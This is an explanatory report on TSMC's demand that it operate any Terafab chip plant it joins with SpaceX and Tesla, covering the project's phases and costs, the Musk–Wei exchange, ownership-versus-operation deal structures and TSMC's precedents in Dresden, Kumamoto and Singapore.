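# TSMC's condition that it must operate any Terafab plant it joins

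## What are TSMC, Terafab and captive chip supply?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is by far the world's largest maker of chips that other companies design. Terafab is a chip-making complex that SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, plan to build in Grimes County, Texas, for their own use. In October 2026 both sides confirmed that they were discussing a partnership, but they disagreed publicly about who would run the plant.

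The disagreement stems from how work is divided in the chip industry. One company may design a chip while another owns the factory that makes it. The factory's owner usually also knows how to run it, but that might not be true at Terafab.

### Fabs, processes and foundries

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 30 centimeters across. A fab is a factory that builds circuits on blank wafers. Its machines lay down a thin film of material, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat the process for the next layer. For most layers, the pattern comes from a photomask, a kind of stencil. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of these steps, and a wafer spends months in the fab. Afterwards, usually in a different plant, workers and machines test the chips, cut them apart and package them. Advanced packaging joins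 several chips, often a processor and its memory, into one unit.

The process is the full recipe for making a chip, including the order of the steps, the tools, and the settings of each tool. Each generation has its own name, such as TSMC's N2 or Intel's 14A. The number in industry terms like "2-nanometer class" identifies a generation and no longer measures any particular feature on the chip. This matters for Terafab because building a plant doesn't provide a process. Anyone with enough money and patience can order etching machines, but to make leading-edge chips with them, a company must either develop a process, which takes years, or get one from a company that already has it.

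Intel built its business on designing processors, making them in its own fabs with its own process, and selling them under its own name, though in recent years it has also looked for outside customers. A foundry only manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia and Apple, for example, own no leading-edge fabs and send their designs to TSMC to be made. This saves each customer tens of billions of dollars, and the foundry can spread the cost of its fabs over many customers and use one company's orders to fill the machines when another's fall. But when capacity is short, the foundry decides who gets it. A customer can partly protect itself with a capacity reservation, a contract that promises it a set amount of a fab's output, often in return for advance payment.

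A company that doesn't want to wait in line for chips can use captive supply, which means chips from a plant that the company controls and that serves it first or only. IBM made chips this way for its own mainframes for decades. In exchange for priority, the company bears the whole cost of the plant when its own demand falls short.

"Controls" is ambiguous in that definition. A company might control a plant by owning it, by running it every day, or by holding a contract for its output. In most captive plants one company does all three, so it doesn't matter which one counts as control. With Terafab, the question is whether owning the plant is enough if another company runs it.

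### TSMC's position

Morris Chang founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 as a company that only makes chips for others, known as a foundry. It sells no chips of its own design, so customers can share their designs without giving them to a competitor. The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC took about 71 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2025, with Samsung second at about 7 percent. These figures exclude the chips that Intel makes for itself and combine old and new processes. TSMC's share is higher in the most advanced processes, where only Samsung and Intel compete with it.

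Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, but it is also building a cluster in Phoenix, Arizona. Supply Chain Dive reported in 2026 that TSMC had finished constructing its second fab there, planned to start high-volume production in it in the second half of 2027, had started on a third and was developing a fourth. TSMC both owns and runs the fabs where it makes advanced chips in the United States, so a plant on SpaceX's land would be a departure.

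### What SpaceX and Tesla plan to build

Terafab is meant to give Musk's companies a supply of AI chips that they control, on a scale they do not expect outside chipmakers to reach. Musk announced it in March 2026 as a $25 billion project (Electrek, 2026). The fullest official description dates from a few weeks later, when TeraFab AI, LLC applied to Texas for relief from school property taxes. The Texas Comptroller's review of the application, *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), includes the company's account of the project.

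In that account, chip design, photomask making, wafer fabrication, advanced packaging and the assembly of finished systems happen on one campus, next to a power plant and a facility for testing computers meant for space. Logic chips, which compute, and memory chips, which store data, need different processes. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* explains that the industry normally makes them in separate fabs and packages and tests them at other sites. SpaceX and Tesla expect a single site to shorten the production cycle and let them revise designs faster.

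The applicant also told Texas that it expected to use process technology beyond the 2-nanometer class "through strategic partnerships with established semiconductor manufacturing and equipment providers." So even the first detailed plan for an independent chip supply assumed help from an existing chipmaker. By August, the first stage was expected to use Intel's 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware.

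The site is at Gibbons Creek Reservoir, roughly 90 miles northeast of Austin and near a closed coal-fired power station. ConstructConnect's *SpaceX, Tesla Set $16.8B Initial Investment for Texas Terafab Chip Complex* reports that, according to SpaceX, the plant will draw its industrial water from the reservoir and will not use local groundwater. The finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet of space for making, packaging and testing chips. On a single floor, that would cover about 3.6 square miles. The land is larger than that, since the parcels in just one of the two school districts involved total 4,240 acres, or 6.6 square miles, though part of that is lake.

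Terafab's ownership is less clear than calling it a partnership suggests. Quartz (2026) called it a joint venture between SpaceX and Tesla, and the project's website, Terafab, lists Tesla, SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI as its founders. But xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also owns the website. SpaceX is also the only parent company of TeraFab AI, LLC, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter review of the filings.

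Tesla's role in Terafab is much less firmly set out in writing. SpaceX's S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public, described only "a general framework for the future development of Terafab" and left each project to a separate agreement, Electrek reported. It also warned investors that neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in the project, according to a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. On May 4, a SpaceX tax manager signing one of the Texas forms for TeraFab AI answered "No" to the question of whether the applicant had any agreements, contracts or letters of intent for the project. The form is among the Texas Comptroller's papers on the last phase. As of that spring, SpaceX owned Terafab, and Tesla was a co-founder and intended customer that had yet to negotiate its stake.

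### One terawatt a year

The name Terafab comes from the project's goal, stated in the S-1 as "one terawatt of compute hardware each year." A terawatt is a trillion watts of power, so the phrase presumably means chips that would together draw that much electricity when running. If each chip drew one kilowatt, a round figure for a large AI processor, that would be a billion chips every year. A terawatt is also about twice the average rate at which the United States uses electricity.

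The last comparison helps explain why SpaceX wants to put most of the chips in orbit, where they would run on sunlight. In the presentation that Supply Chain Dive covered, about 20 percent of Terafab's yearly output was for use on Earth and the rest for space. The project's website lists AI5 and AI6 chips for Tesla, whose uses include the Optimus humanoid robot and the software that drives its cars, and D3 chips for SpaceX's data centers in orbit. The plan includes no outside buyers. According to the headline of *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026), Terafab would supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, which would make it captive supply in the strict sense.

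SpaceX and Tesla project that their combined demand will pass one terawatt a year, which Tom's Hardware describes as well above what the whole world can supply today. This is best read as an ambition, because they haven't said when it will happen and the money they have announced so far covers only the first part of the campus.

### How $16.8 billion relates to $119 billion

On August 6, 2026, the governor of Texas announced that the first phase of Terafab would cost more than $16.8 billion, create 3,000 jobs for engineers, technicians and plant operators, and receive a $30 million state grant (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). Other reported costs for the project are $55 billion and $119 billion. The figures differ because they cover different amounts of the same campus.

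TeraFab AI split the project into up to four phases. The site lies in two school districts, Anderson-Shiro and Iola, so each phase needed two tax applications, for a total of eight. Sums of the planned spending in these applications match all the headline figures.

| Phase | Construction | Anderson-Shiro district | Iola district | Both districts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2026–28 | $10.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $16.8 billion |
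| 2 | 2029–31 | $23.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $38.6 billion |
| 3 | between Phases 2 and 4 | $23.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $38.6 billion |
| 4 | 2035–36 | $15.6 billion | $9.7 billion | $25.3 billion |
| All four | 2026–36 | $73.6 billion | $45.7 billion | $119.3 billion |

The first two phases come to about $55 billion and all four to about $119 billion. These figures fit the county tax filing described in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX files for $55 billion semiconductor fab in rural Texas*, where the $55 billion is for the "initial phases." The $16.8 billion is for Phase 1 alone, about a seventh of the total.

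Most of the table's entries come from the state's files. For Anderson-Shiro, the sources are TeraFab AI's *Description of Eligible Property* for Phase 1, its matching schedule for Phase 2, its estimate for Phase 3 and the Texas Comptroller's record for Phase 4. For Iola, the Phase 2 and Phase 4 amounts come from the Texas Comptroller's papers. The Phase 1 and Phase 3 amounts come from a thread on the Texas A&M fan forum TexAgs, where rocketscience and other users followed the applications. Those two amounts are probably right, because the thread's amounts for the other two phases match the state's papers and its Phase 1 amount is exactly what is needed to reach $16.8 billion.

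That match also suggests that the $16.8 billion covers the same items as the applications. The applications count only property that qualifies for the tax relief, so they leave out the land. Besides chip-making tools, they include gas turbines, large batteries, water treatment, graphics processors and the space-computer test facility. The amount going into the fab itself must therefore be less than $16.8 billion, but the schedules don't show how much less.

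Only Phase 1 is close to a commitment. The applicant told Texas that it would decide after finishing each phase whether to build the next, and that each phase could make chips by itself, so another company could in principle run a single phase without the rest of the campus. Little of the money was due early. Spending on the Anderson-Shiro part of Phase 1 is scheduled at $123 million for 2026, $3.7 billion for 2027 and $6.5 billion for 2028. When the argument over who would run the plant began in October, nearly all the spending was still to come, including the spending on tools, which depends on whose process the fab will use.

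### The research fab at Tesla's factory

News about Terafab often conflates two sites, the one in Grimes County and a much smaller research fab near Austin. Tesla began building the research fab in April 2026 on the north campus of its car factory, according to the Chinese news portal Ifeng, 凤凰网's *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作，运营权成谈判焦点* (2026). Observers treat it as a place to test designs and manufacturing steps before anyone commits to them at full scale in the main plant.

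The Texas applications make the same distinction. TeraFab AI wrote that "prototype fabrication and process validation" were already under way elsewhere in Texas, and that Grimes County would be the main location for full-scale production. If the work already under way refers to the research fab, the claim was overstated, since Tesla had only just started construction when SpaceX signed the forms in May. Progress at the research fab is weak evidence of progress in Grimes County, because Tesla could run a small research line near Austin whatever happens at the main site. TSMC's chairman had the main site in mind when he set his condition.

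## What did Wei and Musk say about who would run the plant?

Each man has said publicly that his own side would run the plant. On October 7, 2026, Musk wrote that his companies would build and run the fab. On October 15, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said TSMC would have to run it. According to an early November report that relied on unnamed sources, Musk was softening his position. By early December neither company had announced an agreement.

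### The exchange in April

Wei and Musk had already argued about Terafab in the spring, over whether Musk could build a fab quickly. On TSMC's first-quarter earnings call in April, Wei said there were no shortcuts and that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. According to Wccftech's *Elon Musk Tells TSMC's CEO That Terafab Wouldn't Exist if the Foundry*, Wei also said that Tesla and Intel were both TSMC customers, and called Intel a formidable competitor.

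The headline gives Musk's answer, which is that there would be no Terafab if TSMC could make enough chips for him. Taken at face value, this means he wants a fab because he is short of chips, and he might not insist on running one if TSMC could promise him enough. But he also wants a supply he controls, which was the subject of his October statements.

### What Musk said in early October

Tim Culpan, a journalist who covers the chip industry, reported in his newsletter, Culpium, that TSMC was exploring a role in Terafab. Musk replied on X that these were just discussions. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Musk also said the two sides had not reached an agreement. When Shilov covered the reply on October 3, TSMC had not commented, and Intel was the only other chipmaker publicly named as a partner.

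Two separate plans were in the news at this point. Musk and TSMC were discussing a role for TSMC in his Terafab plant, and TSMC was reportedly considering a chip manufacturing hub of its own in Texas. DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC* says that Musk's confirmation followed the reports about the hub. On October 5, Times of Oman's *TSMC in talks with Musk over potential role in Texas Terafab* (2026) described the Terafab talks as still at an early stage.

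Musk went further in a second post on X on October 7, writing that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC might at most sublease part of it. Under a sublease, TSMC would rent space on the Terafab site and run its own operation there, while Musk's companies ran the rest. This was consistent with the earlier plan for Musk's companies to use Intel's 14A process but run the plant themselves.

### What Wei said on October 15

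TSMC first spoke about the talks on its third-quarter earnings call, about twelve days after Musk had confirmed them. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) called TSMC's statement the first public acknowledgment of talks between the two sides, but it was only the first from TSMC.

Wei made his statements about Texas while answering analysts' questions on TSMC's earnings call, after the managers' prepared remarks. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a translated transcript with its report on the call, Zhang's *台积电法说会*. In the transcript, Wei discusses new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan in his prepared remarks but doesn't mention Texas or Terafab. So TSMC hadn't planned to announce anything about Terafab that day, or at least hadn't written it into the script.

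The call was in English, which makes the quotations in the English-language press the best guide to Wei's wording. He made three separate statements.

Wei first said that TSMC had recently started "to see outside Arizona" for more capacity and that Texas was one of the options, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. "We sent the teams to Texas to do all the evaluation," he added, according to Duprey (2026), in *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab*. He said most of TSMC's large customers are in the United States and want it to make more chips there. Newtalk reports that he also mentioned help from the US government, and that TSMC had not yet decided to invest. Nothing he described here depended on Musk, so TSMC could build in Texas without a deal with him.

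Wei then said TSMC was "talking to one of our customers who is trying to build a fab," before naming the project as Terafab. According to Duprey, the talks were about whether TSMC could use that fab's capacity. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which customers use TSMC's capacity. It also differs from Musk's plan, which suggests that Terafab would want TSMC's process to make chips for Musk. Wei was answering a question about how TSMC would expand in the United States, and he described Terafab as a place where TSMC might find room to do so. He didn't say whose chips TSMC would make there. Making them for TSMC's other American customers would conflict with the plan for Terafab to supply only Musk's companies.

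According to Zhang's summary, TSMC was looking at Terafab's "idle" capacity. The word "idle" does not appear in the report's own translation of Wei's answer, and it makes little sense for a plant that does not exist yet.

In reply to an analyst's follow-up question, Wei made his third statement, the condition that TSMC must operate any Terafab plant it joins. The accounts agree on the condition but differ on what the analyst asked.

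| Account | What the analyst asked | What Wei left open | What Wei insisted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duprey | Would TSMC own the plant? | "Either way it would be possible" | It "must be run by TSMC" |
| Zhang | Would TSMC own and operate these plants? | Different forms of cooperation | TSMC must operate the plant |
| Newtalk | Could it be a joint venture or take another form? | Any form of cooperation | TSMC must operate the fab |

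According to a fourth account, the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *台積電第三季多賺68% 正評估德州建廠可能*, Wei said that TSMC could either build the fab itself or cooperate with someone else, but that TSMC must operate it.

In both versions of the analyst's question, Wei was willing to negotiate ownership but not operation. The difference matters a little because, if the analyst asked only about ownership, Wei raised operation unprompted, which suggests that TSMC had already settled on the condition. If the analyst asked about owning and operating together, Wei separated the two and gave way only on ownership.

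DigiTimes used "non-negotiable" in the headline of Chen's report, but Wei's own word was "must." He was also speaking publicly during a negotiation, when a company has good reason to state its position firmly.

### Wei gave no reason

None of these accounts has Wei explaining why TSMC must be the operator. The explanations in the press come from other people.

Duprey argues that running the fab would protect TSMC's profit margins, since its plants outside Taiwan already reduce them. Duprey infers this from TSMC's figures, which its managers gave as part of the company's general financial outlook without connecting them to Terafab. But high costs at a Texas fab could lower TSMC's margins even if TSMC ran it, unless the contract made Musk's companies pay them.

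Duprey also quotes Wei as saying that TSMC has "no intention to leave food on the table for others," but this is weaker evidence about Terafab than it looks. In Zhang's transcript, the quote matches a sentence near the end of Wei's prepared remarks, where he was summing up TSMC's expansion in general. The quote shows that TSMC wants as many orders as it can get, but it doesn't explain why TSMC would refuse to let someone else run a fab.

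A day after the call, Chen (2026) reported another reading of it in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*. Unnamed people in the supply chain told DigiTimes that the call's more important message was that TSMC had become more open about using its bargaining power, which comes from its lead in process technology and its manufacturing scale. That power may explain why Wei felt able to set a condition in public, but not why he chose this one when he could have asked for a higher price or a share of the plant.

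### Do the two statements contradict each other?

The press mostly treated Wei's and Musk's statements as contradictory, and according to Duprey's summary, Wei's demand directly contradicts Musk's claim. Whether it does depends on what Wei meant by "the fab".

He may have meant all of Terafab, or at least all of its logic production. If so, the two positions are incompatible, because Musk's companies and TSMC can't both run the same production line.

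Wei may instead have meant only the part TSMC would use. If so, the sublease Musk had mentioned eight days earlier could already meet the condition. TSMC would rent a building, run it with its own staff and process, and leave the rest of the campus to Musk's companies. Those companies could still truthfully say that they built and ran Terafab. The campus's division into self-sufficient phases would allow this arrangement.

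Wei's published words fit either reading. He spoke of using capacity at a fab that a customer was trying to build, which sounds more like renting space than taking over the whole project. But on ownership, he said either way would be possible, which would be an odd answer if TSMC were only renting part of someone else's plant. Zhang's version of the question refers to "these plants", so the condition may have covered any fab TSMC might use in Texas, including one of its own.

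On either reading, Wei's condition rules out TSMC handing over its process for Musk's employees to run. Musk's plan with Intel looks closest to that arrangement. Musk had ruled out having TSMC run the whole plant. Neither man ruled out dividing the site, but they would still have to agree on how much of it TSMC would run and who would get the chips.

### What followed the call

Musk next spoke publicly on SpaceX's call with investors on October 20. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports that he expected faster deliveries from suppliers including ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns, and set a "highly aspirational" target for production. This suggests that his companies were still preparing to equip the plant themselves. It isn't strong evidence, because an owner can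 order machines and then have another company run them, though the choice of machines depends partly on the manufacturing process. Two days later Duprey still described Musk and Wei as at odds, so Duprey had apparently seen no change in Musk's position.

The first sign of movement came in early November, when DigiTimes, citing supply-chain sources, reported that Musk was softening his position and that talks might reopen with TSMC as the main builder and operator. The Chinese portal Ifeng also ran an article about renewed talks, whose headline called the right to operate the plant the focus of the negotiation.

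If the DigiTimes report is right, Musk was prepared to give up most of what he had claimed on October 7. Making TSMC the main builder and operator would go well beyond a sublease and beyond Wei's condition, which concerned only who would run the fab. But the report's sources are unnamed, and "supply chain" usually means companies that sell equipment, materials or construction work to chipmakers. Such companies may learn early who is asking for quotations or hiring contractors, but they are less likely to know what Musk is willing to concede. Some would also gain from a project led by TSMC, whose orders they already know how to fill. The report is also hard to prove wrong because it described something that might happen.

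The word "reopen" is also puzzling, because Wei had said on October 15 that the two sides were still in discussion, and neither company has announced that the talks broke off after that. The talks may have stalled, or the sources may have meant that the two sides would return to a question they had been stuck on.

A few days later, in another DigiTimes report, *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*, Hsiao (2026) wrote that the project planned to make as much memory as the world's largest producer of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Terafab was already courting Japanese and Korean suppliers of equipment and materials, though suppliers and analysts doubted the schedule and the demand.

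The two reports can both be true, even though this one seems to suggest that Musk was still building his own chipmaker. TSMC mainly makes logic chips, so Musk's companies could let it run the logic fab and still try to make memory themselves or with another partner. The argument with Wei would then be about only part of the campus. Nobody on either side has publicly proposed such a split.

Newtalk reports that TSMC promised in October to explain the outcome publicly once the talks reached a definite conclusion. By early December it had not announced one. Musk had not publicly withdrawn his claim that his companies would run the fab, and Wei's condition still stood.

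## How does operating a fab differ from owning it?

The owner of a fab has paid for it and can sell it. The operator staffs it, runs its process and decides each day what the machines make and how. One company owns and operates most fabs, but a contract can separate the roles. Many hotels work this way, with an investor owning the building and a chain such as Marriott running it for a fee. Wei also separated the roles on October 15, when he left open who would own the plant but insisted that TSMC operate it.

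In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership as residual control, meaning the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. A contract about a fab leaves a lot open, because nobody can write down in advance what to do about every faulty machine or late order. The people running the line make many of these decisions in the middle of a shift. The owner could still overrule the operator later, or dismiss it. But if the operator also supplied the manufacturing process, an owner that dismissed it would be left with machines and no process for making chips on them. So TSMC could keep most of the practical control of a Texas fab without owning it.

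### Five rights that a deal can divide

A company that owned only the land and buildings at Terafab could still affect production through the services a fab depends on. A fab needs steady power, very pure water, gases and waste treatment, and the plans put a power plant and water treatment on the same campus.

A fab's tools usually cost more than its building. TeraFab AI's applications for tax relief list chip-making tools as part of its own investment, which suggests that Musk's side expected to own them. *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026), a Hungarian article from HardverFokusz.hu, says that Terafab has already begun ordering from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, but it only summarizes other reports, so it is weak evidence for what Terafab has bought.

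Someone also has to supply the manufacturing process. A newcomer would need both a licence, which is legal permission to use the process, and a transfer, in which the supplier hands over recipes and tool settings and provides engineers to teach the new staff. With only a licence, it wouldn't know how to make a working chip.

The operator's job is separate from all of these, though it can easily conflict with ownership of the tools. On October 10, Musk told a Tesla fan event by video that Terafab would start with existing machines, modify them to process more wafers, and build custom ones wherever production got stuck (박, 2026, *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*). If Musk's companies owned the tools and TSMC ran them, the contract would have to specify who could approve a modification.

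The last right is the claim on the plant's output. A company that owns no part of the plant can hold this right by reserving capacity, and the right can come with a duty to buy. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, for example, the customer pays for its share of the capacity whether or not it orders the chips.

### Five possible deals

TSMC would supply the process in every deal below, so the table covers only the other four rights. Its last two columns compare each deal with Wei's condition and with Musk's October 7 statement that "we will build and run the fab."

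| Deal | Land and buildings | Tools | Operator | First claim on output | Wei's condition | Musk's statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC's own plant, with Musk's companies as customers | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC | TSMC, which sells it to customers | Met | Not met |
| Joint venture run by TSMC | The venture | The venture | TSMC | Whatever the partners agree | Met | Not met |
| Musk-owned plant run by TSMC for a fee | Musk's companies | Musk's companies | TSMC | Musk's companies | Met | Half met, since they build it but don't run it |
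| Sublease | Musk's companies | Probably TSMC | TSMC, in the part it rents | TSMC, unless the lease says otherwise | Met for the rented part | Met |
| Technology licence | Musk's companies | Musk's companies | Musk's companies | Musk's companies | Not met | Met |

If TSMC owned the plant, it would be doing what it already does in Arizona, where it has pledged to invest $265 billion (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*). Musk's companies would place orders like any other customer, perhaps with a capacity reservation. TSMC could build the plant on SpaceX's land or elsewhere in Texas. This deal would give Wei everything he asked for, but Musk would have to give up his plan to build and run the fab himself.

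In a joint venture, a new company would own the fab and the partners would own shares in that company. HardverFokusz.hu says the talks aimed at a joint venture, and that Terafab was offering TSMC funding, an equity stake and fixed purchase agreements. The early November report in 凤凰网 also lists joint investment among the possible topics, but says the shareholdings and the division of work were undecided. The shareholdings wouldn't determine who runs the plant. SpaceX could hold most of the shares and still sign an agreement giving TSMC daily control. SpaceX's directors might then vote on budgets and expansion while TSMC's managers ran production.

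If Musk's companies owned the whole plant and paid TSMC a fee to run it, they would bear the cost of the building and tools. That might appeal to TSMC, since its own overseas fabs lower its profit margins. The main difficulty would be deciding who pays when the fab makes fewer working chips than planned, because the owner could blame the operator, who could blame the building, the tools or the chip design. This deal also comes closest to a compromise, because Musk would build the fab and TSMC would run it.

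Under a technology licence, TSMC would instead hand over its process for Musk's companies to run, which Wei's condition rules out. Chipmakers have made such deals for advanced processes. Samsung licensed its 14-nanometer process to GlobalFoundries, a rival foundry, in 2014, and IBM has helped the Japanese start-up Rapidus develop a 2-nanometer process to run in its own fab. But both suppliers had reasons that TSMC lacks. Samsung could offer its customers a second factory making the same chips, and IBM had already given up its own fabs.

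The two sides could also combine these deals over time. TSMC might run the fab for the first ten years and then hand it to Musk's companies, an arrangement common for toll roads and power plants. Wei didn't say how long TSMC would have to operate the fab. TSMC would still have to transfer its manufacturing process at the handover, so the arrangement would only postpone the disagreement unless the process was old by then.

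### Could a sublease satisfy both?

Of the five deals, only a sublease could fit what both Musk and Wei have said, and only if Wei's condition covers just the part of the site that TSMC would use. According to 박, who cites Reuters, Musk suggested a sublease in response to speculation that TSMC would own and operate Terafab.

TSMC would probably need a building of its own. Companies that share a cleanroom, the filtered hall where the tools stand, usually need a single operator. In 2021 the chipmakers STMicroelectronics and Tower Semiconductor agreed to share a new fab in Agrate, Italy. Tower would install its own tools in a third of the space, and STMicroelectronics would manage operations, with some staff on loan from Tower. If TSMC rented a third of a hall at Terafab on those terms, Musk's companies would run TSMC's tools, and Wei's condition would not be met. One of the campus's self-sufficient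 phases would suit TSMC better.

If TSMC rented the building and owned the tools, it would depend on its landlord for power and water unless it built its own supply. The lease would also have to set how long TSMC could stay, because it couldn't easily move billions of dollars of tools if the rent went up. These are ordinary legal problems that long leases solve in other industries.

The larger problem is that a sublease might not be worth much to either side. TSMC would get space, but it could also get that by buying land elsewhere in Texas. The sublease wouldn't by itself get Musk any chips, because TSMC, as the tenant, would decide whose orders to fill. The November report in 凤凰网 contrasts the new discussions with Musk's earlier willingness to rent out only part of the site, and says TSMC might get a larger role. If that is correct, at least one side had probably decided that a sublease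 wasn't enough.

### Dresden and Kumamoto

TSMC has shared ownership of fabs with its customers several times. The closest recent examples are in Germany and Japan, and TSMC runs both.

European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) is building a fab in Dresden. When TSMC announced the venture in 2023, it said that it would own 70 percent, that Bosch, Infineon and NXP would own 10 percent each, and that "the fab will be operated by TSMC." TSMC expected the total investment to exceed €10 billion. According to NXP's announcement, the fab would process 40,000 wafers a month using TSMC's 28/22-nanometer and 16/12-nanometer technology. TSMC kept both majority ownership and operation of the fab even though these processes, which suit cars and industrial equipment, are far behind the leading edge.

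The plant will be an open foundry, so any customer can order chips from it, including the three European partners, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission approves €5 billion state aid for new microchip plant*. Design & Reuse adds that small firms and European universities will get special access. This openness comes partly from the German government's contribution of €5 billion, about half the cost. The European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024) justified the aid partly by Europe's security of supply. In a shortage, EU law also allows the Commission to require certain subsidized fabs to fill priority orders first. Governments can therefore obtain a claim on a fab's output without owning or operating it.

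If Terafab followed the Dresden model, Musk's companies would be minority shareholders in a plant that also served their competitors. They would probably refuse those terms for a campus they had paid for. But Bosch, Infineon and NXP were each paying for only a tenth of the equity, so their limited rights don't show what a partner could get for half the money or more.

The Japanese venture, Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), began in 2021 with Sony as TSMC's partner. Denso, which makes car parts, joined the next year, and Toyota followed in 2024. Under that year's plan for a second fab in Kumamoto, TSMC would own about 86.5 percent of JASM, Sony 6 percent, Denso 5.5 percent and Toyota 2 percent. JASM is a TSMC subsidiary and uses TSMC's processes. Sony needs JASM's logic chips for image sensors, and Denso needs chips for cars, but neither owns enough of the venture to control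 the plant.

Kumamoto also shows that TSMC can run a fab with its partners' employees working inside. In 2022, the press reported early plans for about 200 Sony employees to work at the first fab on secondment, in a workforce of around 1,700. Musk's companies could ask for something similar in Texas. Their engineers would learn a good deal about running a fab, but TSMC would decide which parts they saw, and the risk to its trade secrets would depend on that choice.

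### The older venture in Singapore

By contrast, TSMC does not control its joint venture in Singapore, Systems on Silicon Manufacturing Company (SSMC). It founded SSMC in 1999 with the Dutch electronics company Philips and an investment arm of the Singapore government. TSMC held 32 percent and Philips 48 percent. Philips later spun off its chip business as NXP, and after the government investor sold its share in 2006, NXP held 61.2 percent and TSMC 38.8 percent. NXP counts SSMC as a subsidiary in its accounts, while TSMC treats it as a company in which it has a significant but not controlling share.

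TSMC nevertheless provided the venture with technology. Its accounts describe a renewable ten-year technical cooperation agreement, signed in May 1999, under which SSMC paid TSMC a percentage of its net selling prices, something like a royalty. SSMC was a foundry with its own staff and management, so TSMC had agreed to supply processes to a fab it didn't control.

The accounts also say that Philips and TSMC together had to buy at least 70 percent of SSMC's capacity, though TSMC alone never had to buy more than 28 percent. If either partner bought less than required and the fab's use dropped below an agreed level, that partner had to compensate SSMC for its unavoidable costs. A similar agreement could work at Terafab under several of the possible deals. Musk's companies would be sure of a share of the output, and TSMC would be less exposed if their plans for robots and orbital data centers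 largely failed.

### Other plants running TSMC's processes

National Semiconductor is another exception besides SSMC. In June 2000 TSMC agreed to transfer several generations of its process technology to the American company for use in its own fab in Maine. This was a true technology licence, the kind Musk would need to run a TSMC process himself. The agreement was supposed to last ten years, but the companies ended it in January 2003. TSMC no longer had to transfer new technology after that, though National kept an option on certain processes.

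Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, started in 1994 as a memory chip maker with TSMC as a leading shareholder, and later switched to foundry work using technology licensed from TSMC. In 2024 Vanguard and NXP announced a new fab in Singapore through a venture called VSMC, with Vanguard owning 60 percent and NXP 40 percent. Vanguard would operate the fab, and TSMC was to license and transfer the underlying processes. TSMC held about 28 percent of Vanguard at the time but had no direct stake in VSMC.

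Vanguard is an affiliate, so TSMC had some influence over how it used the technology. GlobalFoundries is a direct competitor, yet in November 2025 it announced a licence from TSMC for gallium nitride technology, which is used in power supplies and chargers. It planned to use the technology at its fab in Vermont. TSMC had already decided to leave the gallium nitride business, so it could earn money from the technology without helping a rival take orders that TSMC still wanted.

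TSMC has also been more flexible about packaging. In 2024 it signed a preliminary agreement for the packaging company Amkor to package and test chips for TSMC in Arizona. The two companies would choose the methods together, and the candidates they named included TSMC's own InFO and CoWoS. TSMC uses CoWoS to join large AI processors to their memory, so Amkor's work could involve current technology. This matters for Terafab because 凤凰网 lists packaging among the subjects the two sides might discuss. Wei's condition was about operating a fab, so TSMC might accept a different operator for a packaging plant on the same campus.

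### The Intel reports of 2025

The press had already discussed whether TSMC might run fabs it didn't build. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that TSMC was considering a controlling stake in Intel's factories at the Trump administration's request. In March Reuters reported that TSMC had approached Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom about investing in a joint venture. Under that plan, TSMC would have run Intel's foundry business but owned no more than half of it.

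In April, The Information reported a third version, in which Intel and TSMC had reached a preliminary agreement on a venture and TSMC would hold 20 percent. TSMC might share some of its manufacturing methods and train Intel's staff instead of paying for the whole stake in cash. That would be closer to a technology transfer than the plan Reuters described, because Intel's staff would use what TSMC taught them.

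Wei responded two weeks later on TSMC's first-quarter earnings call, saying the company was not in discussions with any other company about a joint venture, technology licensing or technology transfer. The earlier reports could still have been right, since talks could have taken place and ended. TSMC repeated the denial in September 2025, after The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had asked TSMC about an investment.

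None of these reports led to a deal, so they are weaker evidence than Dresden or Singapore. But if Reuters was right, TSMC was willing to own half or less of a fab business, as long as it was the operator, about a year and a half before Wei took that position on Terafab. Wei denied in 2025 that any such talks were going on, whereas in October 2026 he confirmed talks and said publicly what TSMC would require.

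### Is the condition new?

The condition is close to TSMC's usual practice. TSMC runs the fabs that make its most advanced chips, including those in Arizona, and it kept control of operations in Dresden and Kumamoto even though the processes there were older. Since about 2003, other companies have run fabs with TSMC's technology only for mature processes or ones TSMC was abandoning. The earlier agreements with SSMC and National Semiconductor covered more recent technology, but TSMC was then much smaller and had closer competitors.

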